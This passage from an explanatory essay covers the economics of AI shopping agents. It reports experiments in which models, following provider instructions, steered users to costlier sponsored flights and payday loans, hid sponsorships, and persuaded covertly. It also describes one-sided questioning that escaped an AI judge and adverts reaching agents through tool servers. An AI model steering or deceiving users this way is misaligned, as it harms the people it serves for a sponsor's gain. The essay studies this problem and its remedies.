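The economic case for a right of access begins with competition. If a marketplace can exclude every agent but its own, shoppers lose an independent check on its recommendations and an easy way to compare it with competitors. The marketplace then faces less pressure to improve in response to better outside agents. Shahidi and colleagues write that, to providers, platforms' restrictions can look like attempts to monopolise access.

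Platforms reply that outside agents profit from data they did not pay for. A marketplace spends money on collecting reviews, organising its catalogue and removing fraudulent sellers. An agent could use all of this to choose a grill and then buy it elsewhere. Shahidi and colleagues warn that platforms may invest too little in the quality of their data without compensation, but that excessive restrictions could harm competition and consumer choice. They do not say which danger is greater, and this probably differs between a dominant marketplace and a small review site.

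Charging agents for access is a possible compromise. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites and has introduced a way for site owners to charge automated visitors. They defend the idea by arguing that users of a service should pay for the costs they impose on others.

The difficulty is deciding which costs the fee should cover. Suppose an agent's visit costs a marketplace one cent in computing, five cents in data upkeep and a dollar in lost advertising revenue. A six-cent fee would cover the computing and upkeep. A fee of $1.06 would also replace the lost advertising revenue, but many shoppers would stop sending agents. A right of access would therefore achieve little without a limit on the fee. A regulator setting that limit would have to work out how much of the advertising revenue pays for the catalogue and reviews, and how much is profit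 from steering shoppers.

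## How agents are paid for and what payment does to their advice

A platform's access fee would be only one cost of running an agent. The provider also has to pay for computing and earn a return, and how it makes money affects whether it has a financial stake in which grill the shopper buys.

### From commissions to free agents

Shahidi and colleagues begin with human agents, who often charge a percentage of the transaction's value. These fees can be high when one side's gain is the other's loss, as when two estate agents bargain over the price of a house. The best human agents are scarce, and they work extraordinarily hard when the reward for winning is large.

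Neither reason applies to software. A provider can copy a good agent at almost no cost, so a million people can use the best negotiator at once, and a bigger commission does not make a program try harder. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect AI agents to command lower prices. Their argument also depends on competition, because a company with the only good negotiating agent could still charge a lot for it, even if copying it cost almost nothing.

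Computing power could push agent prices back up. If an agent performs better when it runs for longer, people will pay for the extra computing when the stakes are high. Suppose $20 of computing improves the price a buyer gets by 1%. That saves $4 on a $400 grill and $4,000 on a $400,000 house, so only the house buyer should pay for it. If the next $20 saves the house buyer a further 0.1%, or $400, it is still worth buying, but if the $20 after that saves only 0.001%, or $4, it is not.

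Once returns diminish like this, Shahidi and colleagues expect the market to resemble search and social media. Providers might give agents away and sell advertising, or bundle them with phones or delivery. They might also offer a limited free version alongside a premium plan, or charge a subscription plus a fee for each prompt or token. Bargaining could be an exception, because an agent's value there depends on being better than the other side's. Both sides may therefore keep paying for more computing even when neither gains much from it.

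Low running costs make free agents possible, but they do not explain why a provider would choose advertising over a small subscription. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) instead argues that companies turn to advertising because models are expensive to train and operate and their use has grown faster than revenue.

### What each scheme rewards

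Most of the incentives that each scheme creates are easy to infer, though "The Coasean Singularity?" does not work through them. The table also lists payment by outcome, under which a business pays only when the agent completes a task.

| Source of revenue | What the provider gains from | Does it matter which product the user buys? |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage commission | Sales, especially of expensive products | Yes |
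| Advertising, per view or click | Attention to sponsors' products | Not directly |
| Advertising, per sale | Sales of sponsors' products | Yes |
| Bundling with a phone | Phone sales | Only if the user is shopping for a phone |
| Bundling with delivery | Orders the provider can deliver | Partly, since some shops use other carriers |
| Free version and premium plan | Upgrades | No |
| Subscription plus usage fees | Renewals and heavier use | No |
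| Payment by outcome | Completed tasks | Only if the outcome is a sale |

Payment schemes that don't depend on which product the shopper buys also have problems. A provider that charges by the token earns more if its agent deliberates for longer than necessary, and one with a premium plan has a reason to keep the free version mediocre. A customer-service agent paid for each resolved complaint may count customers who gave up as satisfied. But these schemes don't favour a particular seller, and neither do some commissions. If all grill makers paid the same $6 per sale, the provider would want the shopper to buy a grill but would have no reason to prefer one to another.

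Shahidi and colleagues credit bring-your-own agents with "strong user alignment" in their table of agent types, but nothing in their discussion of pricing limits advertising to agents that platforms supply. A shopper may use the same assistant at Amazon and Walmart and get it free because a grill maker sponsors it. LaMontagne, in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, an MIT article about the paper, goes further and tells readers that they own such an agent and that it works for them. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, are more cautious and write that an agent may also serve the aims of developers, platforms and advertisers, which they call "shadow principals".

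An outside agent that earns money only from sponsored sales could therefore give worse advice than a marketplace's own agent, if the marketplace makes the same profit on every grill.

### When steering pays

A provider that steers its users towards sponsored products risks losing them. Suppose a grill maker pays the provider $6 per sale, and the provider expects $60 in future profit from each user. If steering a shopper towards the sponsored grill adds a 5% chance of losing him, the expected loss is $3, so the provider gains $3 overall. The provider breaks even at 10%, and at 15% the expected loss is $9, which leaves it $3 worse off.

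This assumes that steering always works and that the shopper would otherwise have bought something else. If steering changes only one choice in three, it brings in $2 on average, and the break-even point falls to about 3.3%. If steering always works but the user is worth $200, perhaps because he also pays for a subscription, the provider loses money once the added risk exceeds 3%. Subscriptions can therefore restrain a provider even if it also takes money from sponsors, while lock-in weakens that restraint.

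### Advertising and merchant revenue in 2026

Advertising has already reached some of the most widely used AI products. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google brought advertising to AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, on desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by that December. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 and within six weeks was reportedly earning money from them at a rate of about $100 million a year. Salvi and colleagues note that companies now experimenting with sponsored content had earlier called advertising in chat "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

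The format of the advertising matters as much as the revenue. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit which found that ChatGPT shows advertisements below its response, separate from the text that the model writes. OpenAI can then earn money from an advertiser without changing the advice, though it could still have an incentive to shape answers so that the advertisements below them do well.

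Retailers can supply an agent for free and profit from what it sells. Walmart's chief executive told investors in April 2026 that shoppers who used Sparky, its AI assistant, spent roughly 35% more than those who did not (Owens and Law, 2026, *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*). Sparky may not have caused the extra spending, since people with a lot to buy may be more likely to ask for help. In May 2026, Amazon introduced Alexa for Shopping, which combines its shopping assistant with an agent that can buy from other websites. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) complain in the Stanford policy brief *Designing Loyalty* that Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives or whether advertising relationships affect its recommendations.

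Agents can also pick up advertising from the tools they use. Many agents connect to outside tools and data through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues found evidence of advertising on 579 of 101,363 open MCP servers, or 0.57%. Server operators often insert the advertisements themselves, including links that earn them a commission. The share is small, though the census could not examine servers that require a login. Even so, a shopper who pays for an agent without advertising could receive commission-funded suggestions through it. A shop's own sponsored listings can also influence what an agent buys. In *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of agents in simulated shops, sponsored listings cut one model's purchases of the best product from 100% to 63.3%.

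### Experiments with sponsored advice

Several experiments test how models respond to instructions that favour a sponsor. The researchers wrote those instructions themselves, so the results show what a provider could make an assistant do, but not that ChatGPT, Sparky or any other deployed assistant does it.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The instructions encouraged each model to favour the site's sponsors but did not require it. The model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and customer type, and picked the sponsoring airlines at random so that a model's bias for or against an airline would not distort the results.

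Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of the time to those who seemed poorer. Telling a model to act only in the customer's interest often helped, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still frequently recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. A well-intentioned provider would therefore need to test whether its instructions work.

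In a second test, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes suggested a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights, but on average the models did not disclose the sponsorship in 65% of the cases where they suggested the alternative. In a third test, the customer was in financial trouble, and the models had instructions to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models shown promoted the loans at least 60% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did, so a model can generally follow a company's instructions and still refuse a harmful one.

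Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on twelve models, most of them newer, and again found widespread sponsored recommendations. In one older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. The small effect of commission fits the earlier argument that payment influences the provider rather than the software.

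An agent's assigned role may also affect its advice. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) describes an experiment by Wadi and Ma that varies whom a shopping agent works for. The subtitle of their paper, *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026), gives the result as "Role Assignment Induces Sponsorship Bias in LLM Recommenders". If so, the same model could give a shop and a shopper different advice.

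Biased recommendations do harm only if people follow them. Salvi and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people do, with 2,012 frequent eBook readers who each chose a book to receive. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored". When people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would produce. When they used a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not a significant difference. The share was 61.2% when the chatbot was instructed to persuade, and 40.7% when it was instructed to persuade without being noticed.

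Only 22.3% of people in the main persuasion group reported noticing any bias. This allows a rough check on the steering example. Persuasion raised the share of sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points compared with neutral descriptions, which at $6 per sale is worth about $2.06 per shopper. If each user is worth $60, persuasion would lose money if it drove away more than 3.4% of users, or about 15% of those who noticed. If enough users who can detect steering leave, they may therefore protect those who can't.

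The experiment measures influence better than harm. Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, they were no worse on average than the others. Readers could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded were not significantly more likely to do so. After learning which books had been sponsored, about 5 percentage points fewer people in the persuasion groups kept theirs.

Milder commercial pressure may have no effect. Li had GPT-6 Sol ask a simulated shopper one question, after which a separate recommender with no information about sponsorship chose between two products. Telling GPT-6 Sol that the platform benefited from one product, but that it should remain helpful, changed none of the choices in 40 cases, and the sponsored product was chosen 40% of the time with or without that instruction. It was chosen 70% of the time when GPT-6 Sol was told to ask about the sponsored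 product's strong point and leave out its rival's. The test was small and artificial, and its null result does not contradict Wu and colleagues, whose models read the sponsorship instructions and also made the recommendation. It does suggest that a commercial interest in the background need not bias every stage of the advice.

Users can also protect themselves by giving the assistant clearer instructions. Maier and colleagues added a short request to the customer's message, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open models and from 53.0% to zero across two OpenAI models. The request works partly because it replaces a vague wish for a good flight with a clear rule, which is something a shopper who wants a grill that suits his patio can't provide. The researchers did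 not try the request on payday loans, which the same twelve models promoted in at least 79% of replies, and they doubt that people in financial distress are in a position to compare options.

### Disclosure

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. US endorsement guidelines already call for disclosing connections that could affect how much weight people give a recommendation. Genasci Smith and colleagues think these guidelines should in theory cover agents, but it is unclear how regulators will enforce them. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* asks policymakers to ensure either that agents work for their users or that users understand when they do not. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes that general assistants stay neutral and that merchants sell through separate, openly commercial agents.

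People may read a disclosure and follow the advice anyway. Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote certain books, and they labeled each of those books "Sponsored." That group was about twice as good at identifying the promoted books, but 55.5% still chose one, not significantly fewer than the 61.2% who did so without labels. The labels may still have had a small protective effect.

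With agents, a person may never see the label. Only 9.3% of the advertisements that Pouryousef and colleagues found on MCP servers carried an explicit label, and the label goes to the model, which may not pass it on. They propose a standard marker that the user's app would display regardless of what the model writes. This would get the disclosure to users but would not make it more effective. A plain statement of how the provider makes money might do more good when someone is choosing an agent, though none of these experiments tested that.

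### Audits

Auditors could look for steering that users miss, for example by giving an agent the same request with and without a sponsor and comparing the answers. This test relies less on shoppers' vigilance than labels do, and it could catch bias the provider didn't intend, such as models' tendency to favor their own makers' products.

But an assistant can give dishonest advice in a conversation that looks honest. In an example from Li, the sponsor's headphones are the most comfortable, a rival pair is much better on another feature, and battery life is equal. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about the omitted feature truthfully answers "comfort" and gets the sponsor's pair. An AI judge rated the recommendation as consistent with the conversation in all 20 sampled cases of this kind, although five left the simulated shopper clearly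 worse off. The judge did detect the one-sided questions when it assessed what they covered. Auditors therefore have to look for omissions, and they would learn more from the provider's instructions and sponsorship contracts than from transcripts alone.

The measured rate of sponsored recommendations also depends on how it is measured. When Maier and colleagues had three AI judges score the same replies, the rates were 47%, 65% and 71%. In an early version of the test, a limit on the length of a judge's output had cut the measured rate to 4.7%. A rule that let agents favour sponsors in, say, no more than 10% of cases would therefore lead to disputes about method. Comparisons within one test are more reliable, since the large effect of asking for a table appeared with all three judges.

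### A duty of loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure does not remove the conflict of interest. They want the law to treat the developers and deployers of some agents as fiduciaries, who must put the user's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. The duty would fall on companies because software has no legal personality and no assets to pay damages. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships, avoid steering users in ways that materially undermine their interests, use data only for the task unless the user agrees otherwise, and get consent before certain high-stakes actions. The duty would apply first in sectors such as health care and finance, where similar obligations already exist.

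This would require new law, because under existing agency law the principal must directly control the agent's actions, and users do not control a provider in that way. Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act in June 2026. It would require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, and forbid an agent acting for a user from benefiting itself at that user's expense. The act was still a discussion draft in August.

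One objection is that loyalty is too hard to define for systems that even their makers do not fully understand. Owens and Law reply that if companies cannot ensure that their agents act in good faith, that is an argument against releasing them. This is persuasive for an agent that manages someone's savings, but less so for one that recommends grills, where a mistake does little harm and the shopper may not know what he wants. Loyalty is easy to define in their own example, an agent that must find the cheapest flight meeting the traveller's criteria.

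Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. Genasci Smith and colleagues acknowledge that users cannot see most breaches and would usually lose too little to sue. A shopper who overpays by $40 will not hire a lawyer, even if a million others have done the same, for a total of $40 million. A regulator could act for all of them, but only if it can detect the steering, so a duty of loyalty depends on audits. Penalties must also be large enough to make up for the breaches the regulator misses. In the example where steering earns the provider $3 a sale after allowing for lost users, a regulator that catches one steered sale in fifty would have to fine the provider more than $150 for each sale it catches to make steering unprofitable.
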